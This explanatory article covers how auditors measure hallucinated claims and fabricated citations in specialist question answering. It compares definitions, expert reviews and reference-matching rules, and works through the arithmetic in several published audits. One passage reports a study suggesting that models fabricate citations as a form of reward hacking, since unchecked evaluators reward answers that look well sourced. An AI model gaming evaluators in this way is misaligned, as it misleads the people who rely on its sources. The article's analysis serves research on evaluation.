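# Measuring hallucination in domain question answering: how to check whether a model's claims and sources are verifiable

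## What does it mean to check the claims and sources in an answer?

When a language model answers a specialist question in medicine, law, science or engineering, it can make plausible but false statements or rely on sources that don't exist. Researchers call this hallucination. To measure it, auditors put questions to a model and check the claims and citations in its answers. A claim is a statement that someone could check and find true or false. A citation is a pointer to a source, such as a bibliographic reference, a link, the name of a court case or a named guideline. Auditors usually report a hallucination rate, which is the share of checked items they judged to be hallucinated. This rate means little unless they state what they counted as an item and what they counted as a hallucination, because published audits differ on both.

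### How a model comes to name a source

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation. It learns what is likely from a very large body of text, in which, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, nothing is labelled true or false. A large enough model gets regular patterns such as spelling and matching brackets right, but not rare, arbitrary facts such as one person's birthday, because no pattern predicts them. In a reference, the order of surname, year, title and journal follows a pattern, as does the vocabulary of titles in a given field, but who wrote which paper in which year is an arbitrary fact. A model can therefore compose a well-formed reference, on the right subject and with plausible authors, to a paper that does not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), an audit of ten models,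 describes such references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone looks them up.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical version of the argument. It shows that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate after this first stage of training should be at least the share of those facts that occur only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing raises the expected score. The team also asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles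 with three different years, all wrong.

Those three models answered closed-book, from their training alone. When web search is on, the software around the model queries a search engine and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes its answer and links with that text available. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes search as standard at all major providers.

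Models without search still often fabricate references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked such models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in the indexes the researchers searched. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Search reduces fabrication considerably but does not eliminate it. Among the ten search-equipped systems that Rao and colleagues compared on one set of research questions, between 3% and 13% of the cited links had apparently never existed. They suspect that some systems blend the addresses of pages they have retrieved, but could not confirm this without access to the products' internals.

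Those two audits counted different things, so comparing their rates does not show what search itself contributes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without search on research questions. Search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, both of which have since been replaced by newer models. The share of claims that the cited source did not support was much higher, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for the Claude model and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. It may have stayed high partly because many research papers are PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they had found. An auditor of a system with search will therefore find fewer invented sources, and real sources that the answer misreports will make up a larger share of the errors.

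The earliest audits date from the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, looked up 115 references from ChatGPT-3.5 and found that 47% did not exist, 46% existed but had wrong details, and 7% were right. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in the same year and, according to Naser, found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Later figures vary widely. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 7.13% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in every element. Topaz and colleagues found that 55.4% were fabricated across 26 models, which is higher than the 47% found in 2023. The studies used different models and questions, so these figures do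 not show a steady decline.

### Four questions about a cited claim

A reader who meets a claim with a source attached can ask four things:

- Does the source exist?
- Are its details right (authors, title, year, identifier)?
- Does it support the claim, meaning that it states or entails it?
- Is the claim true?

A made-up example shows how the answers come apart. Suppose a medical librarian asks a closed-book model how reliable ChatGPT's references were in 2023, and the model replies:

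"Identifier Errors in Machine-Written Reference Lists" (Harlow and Petrescu, 2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 gets the PubMed number wrong more often than any other part of a medical reference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) report that only 7% of ChatGPT-3.5's medical references are fabricated.

PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives each paper a number. The claim about those numbers is true, because a wrong number was the most common error in the 2023 audit. But Harlow and Petrescu do not exist, and neither does their article. A librarian should check both the claim and the source, since checking only one might mean rejecting a sound claim or passing on a fabricated reference.

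The 7% claim, by contrast, cites a real article and gives the right name and year. The figure 7% does appear in the article, but as the share of references that were both real and correct; 47% were fabricated. An existence check would pass this citation because it tests only whether the cited document is real.

Audits have found references that are correct in some details and wrong in others. In an audit by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier almost equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Where the author lists could be compared, Opus had them right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. The typical error across all models was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. Other responses gave a real title with another paper's identifier, such as a paper on fatty tissue and the heart with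 the PubMed number of one on orthodontics.

A reference can also be accurate in every detail and still not support the claim. Fan and colleagues describe a model that claimed SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the SimpleQA paper as its source. The citation details were correct, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. To catch this error, a person or another model had to read the source, not just the reference list.

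A source can support a claim that is false, because the source may be wrong, out of date or based on poor evidence. This is a growing worry in medicine. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A model can report such a paper accurately and still repeat a claim that has no real evidence to support it.

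Few audits address all four questions. The test of 26 models covered whether references existed and had correct details, but left for later work whether they supported the claims. In 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues lacked the resources to check whether the text around the references was accurate.

### Competing definitions of hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, many researchers used it to mean simply a factually wrong answer.

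An answer can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not in another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

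Three definitions of hallucination matter for audits. OpenAI uses the broadest, "plausible but false statements". Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding. In practice, they count a claim as hallucinated if its reference is faulty or the source does not support it.

The third comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which separates hallucination from factual error. It defines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the text supplied to the model, such as a document to summarise. Factuality is judged separately, against the outside world. Asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held, a model whose training data ends in 2023 will name Tokyo. That answer is now false, but it agrees with the training data, so under this taxonomy it is not a hallucination. Conversely,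 a summary that adds a true fact missing from the document is hallucinated. The labels are easy to confuse. Naser's summary of *HalluLens* reverses them, and Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for contradictions of external reality as well.

Applied to the librarian's two claims, the definitions give different counts:

| Hallucination means | True claim, fabricated source | False claim, real source | Can an outside auditor test it? |
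|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Only if the citation itself counts as a claim | Yes | Yes, where the field has an agreed answer |
| A claim without support in its cited source | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor can read the source |
| Output inconsistent with supplied text | Not applicable: closed-book | Not applicable: closed-book | Yes, with that text in hand |
| Output inconsistent with training data | Unknown | Unknown | Rarely |

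Checking an answer against a model's training data is hard because outsiders seldom know what the data contained. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues address this by writing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a fact from another source, so an answer that conflicts with Wikipedia may still agree with the training data. A second HalluLens test avoids this problem by using questions about things that do not exist, such as animal species whose names combine parts of real ones. Any model that describes them has made the description up.

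Testing for falsehood requires no access to the model, but it does require a reference answer. Some fields lack one, including life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) note in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* that published estimates of emissions from bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on where the analyst draws the boundaries of the system. A model could give almost any figure in that range and still agree with a published study.

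Some claims can't be confirmed as true or false. Liu and colleagues label these "unknown" and would not automatically call them hallucinations. HalluLens counts unverifiable answers as hallucinated in its short-answer test, on the ground that the model should have been able to answer. This difference alone could lead two auditors to report different hallucination rates for the same answers. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify the "world" against which it judges claims, whether that is a document, a database or established fact.

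### Why auditors start from citations

Of the four questions, whether a cited source exists depends least on opinion. Donaldson and colleagues chose citations as a proxy for hallucination because experts can verify them "easily and objectively", whereas they may disagree over whether a technical explanation is right. The results are also easy to count. Fan and colleagues instruct models to give a citation with each factual claim so that the checker knows which document to open.

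Professions had reasons to want sources long before language models existed. Standards for life cycle assessment require independent review, and reviewers need citations to trace a figure or a choice of method to its origin. According to the Lancet letter, readers and policy makers cannot evaluate medical evidence when a reference points to a study that does not exist. Courts expect to find the cases that lawyers cite. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues mention among the harms already done, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented.

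A drawback of auditing by citation is that asking for references changes what a model does. Naser put the same topics to ten models without requesting sources and found no formal citation in any of 3,030 responses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured the effect of the request on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained versions but not in the base models, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two. A control prompt that demanded a longer answer without mentioning sources did not account for the rise.

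Naboulsi suggests that training may reward answers for looking well sourced, since a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check. The experiment does not prove this, and the results would also make sense if the model was simply doing what it was asked. Either way, the fabrication rate from an audit that asked for references may not apply to answers given without such a request.

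## How do experts audit a model's answers in their field?

In an expert audit, specialists write questions, researchers collect answers from several models, and practitioners mark the errors in those answers. Donaldson and colleagues published such an audit for life cycle assessment in October 2025. They gave 22 tasks to 11 general-purpose models, and 17 practitioners returned 168 reviews of the answers. The team describes its procedure in enough detail for readers to trace how individual judgments became published rates, and to see where the numbers do not match the formula.

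### Questions, models and reviewers

The team knew of no existing set of short questions and answers on life cycle assessment, so it wrote its own with suggestions from a panel of experts. Some questions are in the style of an introductory exam, while others test skills that practitioners need in real studies. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, summaries and requests for citations. The team aimed for short answers because a volunteer can judge a paragraph quickly but may not finish a full assessment report. Writing new questions also made it unlikely that the answers were in the models' training data.

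The team had the models answer closed-book, partly to imitate an inexperienced user, and acknowledges that this makes invented references more likely. The models ranged from Gemma 3 and Phi-4, which are small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines, to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced these early-2025 ones.

The reviewers came from a United Nations Environment Programme working group on AI and life cycle assessment, from its members' professional networks and from social media. The team asked for at least five years of experience but did not verify it. It discarded 30 reviews that were incomplete or came from people who had not signed in.

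The review website showed practitioners the prompt and the full answer but hid the model's name, since a well-known brand might sway ratings in either direction. DeepSeek-R1 still stood out because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the website displayed the reasoning and the answer without separating them. This confused reviewers, and the team suspects that it lowered the model's scores.

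### Marking an answer

Reviewers began by saying whether the answer contained any inaccurate or misleading information. If the task asked for citations, they then drew a box around each one, choosing a colour to show their verdict:

- The citation is correct and relevant.
- The document does not exist.
- The document exists but is not relevant.
- The document exists but the reviewer could not access it.

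The experts then rated scientific accuracy and quality of explanation from 1 ("poor") to 4 ("expert / better than human"), and answered yes-or-no questions about format and harmful content. The team told them to ignore the citations when rating the explanation, so that an invented reference would not lower the score of a clear explanation.

The coloured boxes show whether a cited paper exists, but only loosely whether it supports the claim. A paper can be relevant without stating the claim that cites it. No colour covers a real paper cited with the wrong author or year, so two reviewers could mark the same reference differently.

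Having to mark every citation probably helped reviewers catch errors they would otherwise have missed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to judge a small open model's answers about the scientists' own papers. Only one noticed invented citation details when reading without a checklist, and that was because the model had got the scientist's own name wrong. Eight found some when they used a checklist that asked about such details.

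### What the reviewers found

Reviewers judged that 37.2% of responses contained inaccurate or misleading information. The rate was lowest, at 25%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Llama 4 models, and highest, at 62.5%, for DeepSeek-R1. Reviewers could answer only yes or no, so an otherwise good answer with one error counted the same as an answer that was wrong throughout. The trial round had also shown that reviewers might mark an accurate answer as misleading because of its explanation or formatting. The 37.2% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that contained a false statement, and it is an even poorer guide to the share of individual claims that were false.

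In their discussion section, Donaldson and colleagues instead say that about one in five answers contained factual errors, but they show no calculation. They may have left out answers that were misleading but not false, though that is a guess. Anyone citing the audit would do better to use 37.2% and quote the question that reviewers answered.

The 37.2% figure also doesn't fit a total of 168, since no whole number out of 168 gives that percentage. The chart behind it counts 196 responses, and 73 out of 196 is 37.2%. The larger total may include reviews that the team left out of its other results.

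The team reports citation hallucination rates of up to 40% for some models, with larger models generally having lower rates. Reviewers marked no citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova or OpenAI models as hallucinated, but the team had too few citations to conclude that these models never invent them.

Clear explanation was a poor guide to accuracy. Gemma 3 had the lowest average rating for accuracy, 2.11, and GPT-4.1 had one of the highest, 2.81, but their ratings for explanation were close, at 2.67 and 2.76. No model reached an average of 3, or "good", for accuracy.

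The audit can't show how far the experts agreed, because only a handful of answers got more than one review. There were 168 reviews, too few to cover the 242 answers there would have been if every model had answered every task once, and some answers got no review. As a substitute for a measure of agreement, the team reported the standard error of each model's ratings, which reflects how widely they were spread. But ratings can vary because reviewers disagree or because some tasks are harder, and the standard error doesn't separate the two causes.

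### From coloured boxes to a hallucination rate

To turn the boxes into a rate, Donaldson and colleagues define the hallucination score of one answer as

h = x / N

where N is the number of citations in the answer and x is the number of *correct* ones. As printed, the formula measures the opposite of hallucination. An answer with five sound citations would score 100%, and an answer with five invented ones would score zero.

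The mistake is probably in the write-up rather than the results. The team seems to have counted bad citations, since it praises models for which reviewers marked no hallucinated citations and its chart plots inaccurate ones. But the formula doesn't specify which citations count as bad. The denominator is also uncertain, because the accompanying text describes dividing by the number of *verifiable* citations, not all citations.

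An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives five citations, and a reviewer marks two as correct and relevant, one as non-existent, one as real but irrelevant, and one as inaccessible. The same five boxes can produce any of these rates:

| Citations counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (the printed formula) | All five | 2/5 = 40% |
| Non-existent | All five | 1/5 = 20% |
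| Non-existent | The four left without the inaccessible one | 1/4 = 25% |
| Non-existent or irrelevant | The four left without the inaccessible one | 2/4 = 50% |

The 40% in the top row matches the audit's highest reported rate only by coincidence.

The right rate depends on what the auditor wants to know. The best figure for the share of fabricated citations is 20%, because reviewers were supposed to use the "inaccessible" colour only for documents that exist. If they also used it for references they could not trace, nobody knows whether the fifth document is real, and it makes more sense to leave it out and report 25%. The share that fail on either existence or relevance is 50%, which also leaves out the fifth document because nobody can judge the relevance of a document they have not read.

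Subtracting the printed score from 100% would give 60%, which is still wrong because it counts the inaccessible document as a hallucination. If only verifiable citations are in the denominator, the subtraction gives 50%, the same as the bottom row of the table. The team may have intended this calculation. It has released its code and data, so another researcher could check.

The way an auditor combines answers can also change the measured fabrication rate. The team describes averaging the scores of a model's answers, which gives each answer equal weight however many citations it contains. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is invented, and another has nine, all real. The average of the two fabrication rates is 50%, but only one citation in ten is invented. An answer with no citations has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. A model that cites only when its citations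 are likely to be real could therefore look better than one that always tries to cite, even if it leaves most of its claims without a source.

### What goes wrong without experts

Software can score thousands of answers in the time an expert takes to read a few, but it may measure the wrong thing. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) uses several automatic metrics to compare answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and human experts to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. One metric, the total hallucination score, takes the number of factual-looking claims per hundred words and subtracts references to real-world evidence and any signs that the text is fiction, without testing whether the claims are true.

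On the medical questions, the physician's answers averaged 14.93 factual-looking claims and no references, for a score of 14.93. The model's answers averaged 4.97 claims and 1.78 references, for a score of about 3.2. By this measure, a board-certified physician hallucinated more than four times as much as GPT-3.5. The physician named "med school" when pressed for a source, and explained that doctors do not cite sources when they talk to patients.

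Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the start. A political consultant had helped write the voting questions, whereas the researchers wrote the medical ones and asked the physician only for answers. The voting scores looked more sensible, at 9.2 for the expert and 11.0 for the model, but this is weak evidence that early involvement made the difference. Questions about voting rules have a single legal answer, and people who work in politics are more used to citing the rules. A score that penalises claims without references would also misjudge any expert who answers from memory, whoever wrote the questions. The case does show why an expert should see the scoring rule before anyone uses it, since a physician could have quickly pointed out the problem.

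Experts and the people who build the systems also notice different errors. In an earlier stage of their study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists and a model developer label what was right or wrong with 68 answers. Of the 49 labels they created, 20 were used by both, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it muddled the order of the tests and left out the main one, which had taught the engineers most of what they learned.

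### The librarians' audit

Some experts have already written the answers an audit needs. Librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center summarise published evidence for clinicians who have a question about a patient's care. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) took 216 questions these librarians had answered since 2010 and put them to GPT-4 in March and April 2024.

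Before anyone submitted a question, two librarians agreed on the critical points in the original summary. Two reviewers then independently checked whether the model's answer covered those points, and a third person settled the 34 cases where they disagreed. Of the 216 answers, 180 (83.3%) covered every critical point and 35 covered some. The remaining answer covered none and named the wrong gene for a disease.

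The librarians' prompt did not ask for references, because the team knew that models often fabricate them, but many answers included some anyway. In Naser's audit, by contrast, models that were not asked for sources gave no formal citations. The librarians' prompt did ask for a summary of evidence, which may have led the models to include references.

The team drew 66 of these answers at random and assigned each to a pair of librarians, who searched for its references in PubMed, Google, Google Scholar and on journal websites. They found 60 of the 162 references (37%). Some of the other 102 may be real but too sparse to trace, since the references consisted of various combinations of author, journal and year.

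The model did well on conclusions but badly on references, so an auditor who checked only one would have missed the difference. Neither result shows whether a clinician could rely on the answers. The librarians did not check facts that the model had added to the critical points, so an answer could be rated correct and still contain a dangerous error. They also did not check whether the 60 real references supported the statements that cited them.

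A follow-up, *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026), compared the main points of 225 chatbot answers to 45 questions with those of new summaries by librarians. It no longer treated the librarians' summaries as the standard of correctness, because no clinician had reviewed them. Only 20.9% of the answers matched completely. This does not mean that chatbots had become worse since the earlier audit, because an answer now fell short of a full match if either it or the summary included a point that the other lacked. Most of the partial matches were of this kind, with no disagreement on the points that both covered.

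Only one answer did not match the librarian's summary at all. In it, ChatGPT cited a source for the opposite view, which other chatbots reported as one of several in the literature. An auditor who assumed the summary was correct would have marked the answer wrong, even though the literature may be divided on the question. However, the reviewers knew which text came from a chatbot, and one reviewer in each pair had written the summary being compared.

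### What expert checking costs

A Vanderbilt librarian takes about eight hours to prepare an evidence summary, so the 45 in the follow-up took roughly 360 hours before anyone compared them with a chatbot's answers. Norman and colleagues estimate that medical, legal or scientific consultants usually charge several hundred dollars an hour. The life cycle audit had no specific funding and relied on volunteers, and the number of reviews they completed limited its size.

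Checking by non-specialists takes much less time. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators from a Japanese company each judged 1,952 claims and together spent 294 hours, or about three minutes per judgment. They had up to ten web pages to consult for each claim and did not need to search the literature themselves. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single difficult claim in specialist work can take hours to check. That study, which covered long research reports written by AI systems, needed more than 400 hours from doctoral students at about $30 an hour, which comes to at least $12,000.

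Norman and colleagues reply that this is little compared with the cost of training a model, and that many teams can reuse expert knowledge until the field changes. This is a good argument for sharing questions and reference answers, but it works less well for audits like the one in life cycle assessment, where someone has to read each new model's answers. Public questions may also end up in the training data of later models, and those models would then do better on them than on unfamiliar questions.

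Hired experts can also give wrong verdicts. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral students to judge claims in their own specialities, and hid test claims with known answers among the rest. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. Working alone, the students judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, even though they had to pass this test to receive full pay.

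The students did much better when they reviewed an AI system's arguments. Whenever the system's verdict on a claim differed from the current one, it had to present evidence, and the student decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of that gain may have come from looking at a claim again. Still, an auditor with a small budget might get more from experts by asking them to settle disputed verdicts than to check every claim from scratch.

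## When does a reference count as existing?

Before calling a reference fabricated, an auditor has to decide which details must match a real publication and how far to search for one. Published audits use different rules.

### Rules for human checkers

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. They then looked for each of the 176 references in a fixed order:

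1. Search Google Scholar for the reference.
2. If no match appears, search for the full list of authors, in case they wrote something similar.
3. Search for the full title.
4. Repeat the process in Google, in the article databases Scopus and PubMed, and in the library catalogue WorldCat.
5. Look through the cited volume and issue of the journal, and use the search function on the publisher's website.

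The contents list of the cited issue gives the best evidence that an article does not exist, because it shows whether the article is in that issue. A failed search may only mean that the database lacks the article.

The team counted a reference as real if it found a publication that closely matched both the title and the authors, even if the volume, page range or DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for an article) was wrong. By this rule, 35 of the 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had at least one error. If every detail had to be correct, 99 references (56%) would have been rejected. The paper's conclusion gives this share as "nearly two-thirds", which is more than its counts support.

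The results also support the team's decision not to rely on DOIs. GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A checker who only tested whether the DOI worked would have accepted all 21 references. Among the real references that came with a DOI, 38% had the wrong one, so rejecting every reference with a wrong DOI would have excluded many real papers.

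The rule's weak point is the word "closely", because the paper sets no limit on how large an error can be. Of the references the team accepted as real, 22 had an error in the title and 21 had an error in the author list. Another checker might have called some of these references fabricated.

Dhaimade and Henderson (2026) used a much broader category for bad references. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, they asked GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 to answer 331 exam questions for gum disease specialists and give a verifiable citation for each answer. One specialist graded the citations as completely valid, partially correct or critically wrong. The "critically wrong" grade included citations that were fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated to the question.

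The study reports a hallucination rate of 5.59% for Claude. For GPT-5.0, the rate was 32.01% when the questions came one at a time and 51.53% when they all came in a single prompt. (The article attributes the 32.01% to GPT-4.0, but its methods section says that only GPT-5.0 and Claude had their citations tested.) The rate appears to include partially correct citations as well as critically wrong ones, since about two-thirds of GPT-5.0's citations were completely valid when the questions came one at a time. It therefore does not measure how many sources were invented. Counting only the critically wrong citations would not measure that either, because a real textbook that the reviewer could not open would have received the same grade as a fabricated one. When GPT-5.0 had all the questions at once, about 62% of its article citations were completely valid, compared with 36% of its book citations.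 Some of that gap may be because books are hard to get hold of.

The top grade also combines separate questions, since a citation had to be real, be accurate and support the answer to earn it. An accurate reference to a real paper that only partly supported the answer would have received the next grade down.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, kept errors of different severity apart. In March 2026 they asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, all with search turned off, for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Two specialists who did not know which model had written which reference checked all 300 in PubMed, Google Scholar and Crossref (the registry where most journals record their DOIs), and tested the DOIs themselves. They scored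 each reference from 0 to 3:

- 0 for a fully accurate reference
- 1 for a minor error, such as a typing mistake in a name or a wrong page number
- 2 for a major error, such as the wrong title, author, journal or year
- 3 for a reference to a publication that does not exist

The audit counts any reference scoring above 0 as a hallucination, which gives a rate of 55.0%. Only 28.3% scored 3. The table shows the rate for each cut-off. The overall figure in the middle row comes from adding up the three models' results.

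| Counted as hallucinated | All 300 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error (1 to 3) | 55.0% | 23% | 69% | 73% |
| Major error or worse (2 or 3) | 40.0% | 10% | 44% | 66% |
| No such publication (3) | 28.3% | 8% | 27% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 look almost equally unreliable in the top row. In the bottom row, Grok-4's rate is nearly twice GPT-5.3's, though with only 100 references from each model the difference could be due to chance. A reader who wants to know how often a model cites papers that do not exist needs the bottom row, because the headline figure of 55.0% would be badly misleading.

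The two specialists gave the same score to 286 of the 300 references. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91. However, the audit coded the identifiers of three fabricated references as correct, although its rules required a correct identifier to lead to a real publication with the cited title and authors. Either those three references existed, or the coding was looser than the article's rules required.

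The search can also be too narrow. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 patients' questions about the skin disease rosacea to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then asked each chatbot for the references it had used. One person looked for the 298 references in PubMed and Google Scholar. A reference counted as inaccurate if the publication could be found but some details were wrong, and as hallucinated if it could not be found.

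The rule is clear, but both databases mainly cover scholarly literature. The prompt asked for a "journal/source" and a web address, so the chatbots could cite patient leaflets and medical society websites. A real leaflet could easily be missing from both databases. The request was also odd because search was off and the chatbots had not consulted any outside source. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions and only 43 in total, compared with 152 from ChatGPT. For individual questions, the hallucination rate ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek.

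### How a program matches references

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, checked 17,443 references from four closed-book models with a program that works in four steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI. If this fails, label the reference Unresolved.
2. Look for candidate records. The program looks up the DOI in Crossref, if there is one, and then searches for the title in both Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, and Crossref. Each title search returns up to five candidates.
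3. Score how well each candidate matches the reference.
4. Turn the score into a label.

The score is a weighted sum:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a is the overlap between the authors' last names, and v is the similarity of the venues, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The year score y is 1 for the same year, 0.5 for a difference of one year, and 0 for anything else. The title has the largest weight because it best distinguishes one paper from another. A reference is labelled Existing if it scores 0.85 or more, Unresolved if it scores at least 0.60 but less than 0.85, and Fabricated if it scores below 0.60 or the searches return no candidate.

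Suppose a model gets one word of a title slightly wrong (t = 0.95), names one of two authors correctly (a = 0.5), is a year out (y = 0.5) and gives a journal name that only loosely resembles the real one (v = 0.4). The score is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.57 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.02 = 0.765

so the program labels the reference Unresolved. A person following the rule from the mental health study would find the same paper and would have to decide whether one author out of two is a close enough match.

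An exact title is worth 0.60 by itself. If a model attaches invented authors, a wrong year and a wrong journal to the title of a real paper, the reference still scores high enough to be labeled Unresolved rather than Fabricated, as long as the program finds the real paper. A reference with a paraphrased title can pass as Existing if the authors, year and venue are all correct, because a title similarity of 0.75 is then enough to bring the total to 0.85.

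A real document can be labelled Fabricated because neither Crossref nor Semantic Scholar covers everything. A search for a book or government report that is missing from both may return no candidate. The team gives preprints, workshop papers and articles in regional journals as likely examples.

The formula gives no points for the DOI. The program uses the DOI only to find a record to compare with the reference, so an invented reference with a working DOI and the wrong title still does not count as existing.

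The Unresolved label covers both real papers with incomplete or conflicting details and invented references that partly resemble something real. Across the tests, 36% to 61% of references received this label. The team checked a sample by hand and found that nearly half were fabricated.

### Small differences between programs

Naser used a similar method to audit ten models, checking references against Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. The title counts for 60 points out of 100, and the authors and year for 20 each. References with 80 points or more are "confirmed", those with 65 to 79 are "probable", and the rest are hallucinated. However, the headline hallucination rates also include probable matches.

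The two programs also measure title similarity differently. Naser's divides the number of words the two titles share by the number of distinct words across both. Zhao, Tang and Qian use the token-set ratio, which, as usually implemented, gives the maximum score whenever one title contains all the words of the other.

This matters when a reference leaves out a subtitle, as many do. Naser's own paper, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, has a long subtitle, and a reference without it has 7 of the 22 distinct words in the full title. By the published description of Naser's method, that reference would score 59 and count as hallucinated, even with the right author and year. The token-set ratio would give the short title the maximum score.

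The token-set ratio has the opposite weakness. An invented paper called "Phantom Citations in Academic Writing" would also get a perfect title score if the search returned Naser's paper, because every word of the invented title appears in the real subtitle.

The table applies both formulas to six invented cases. It gives no points for a wrong venue or, in Naser's formula, for a wrong year.

| Reference | Zhao, Tang and Qian | Naser |
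|---|---|---|
| Real title; wrong authors, year and venue | 0.60, Unresolved | 60, hallucinated |
| Real title and year; wrong authors and venue | 0.75, Unresolved | 80, confirmed |
| Real title and authors; year off by two, wrong venue | 0.80, Unresolved | 80, confirmed |
| Real title and year; half the authors right, wrong venue | 0.85, Existing | 90, confirmed |
| Real paper without its long subtitle; all else right | 1.00, Existing | 59, hallucinated |
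| Real report missing from every database | No candidate, Fabricated | No match, hallucinated |

As the second row shows, a reference with a real title and year counts as confirmed in Naser's rates even if every author is invented. This makes the rates unreliable for judging whether models name the right people.

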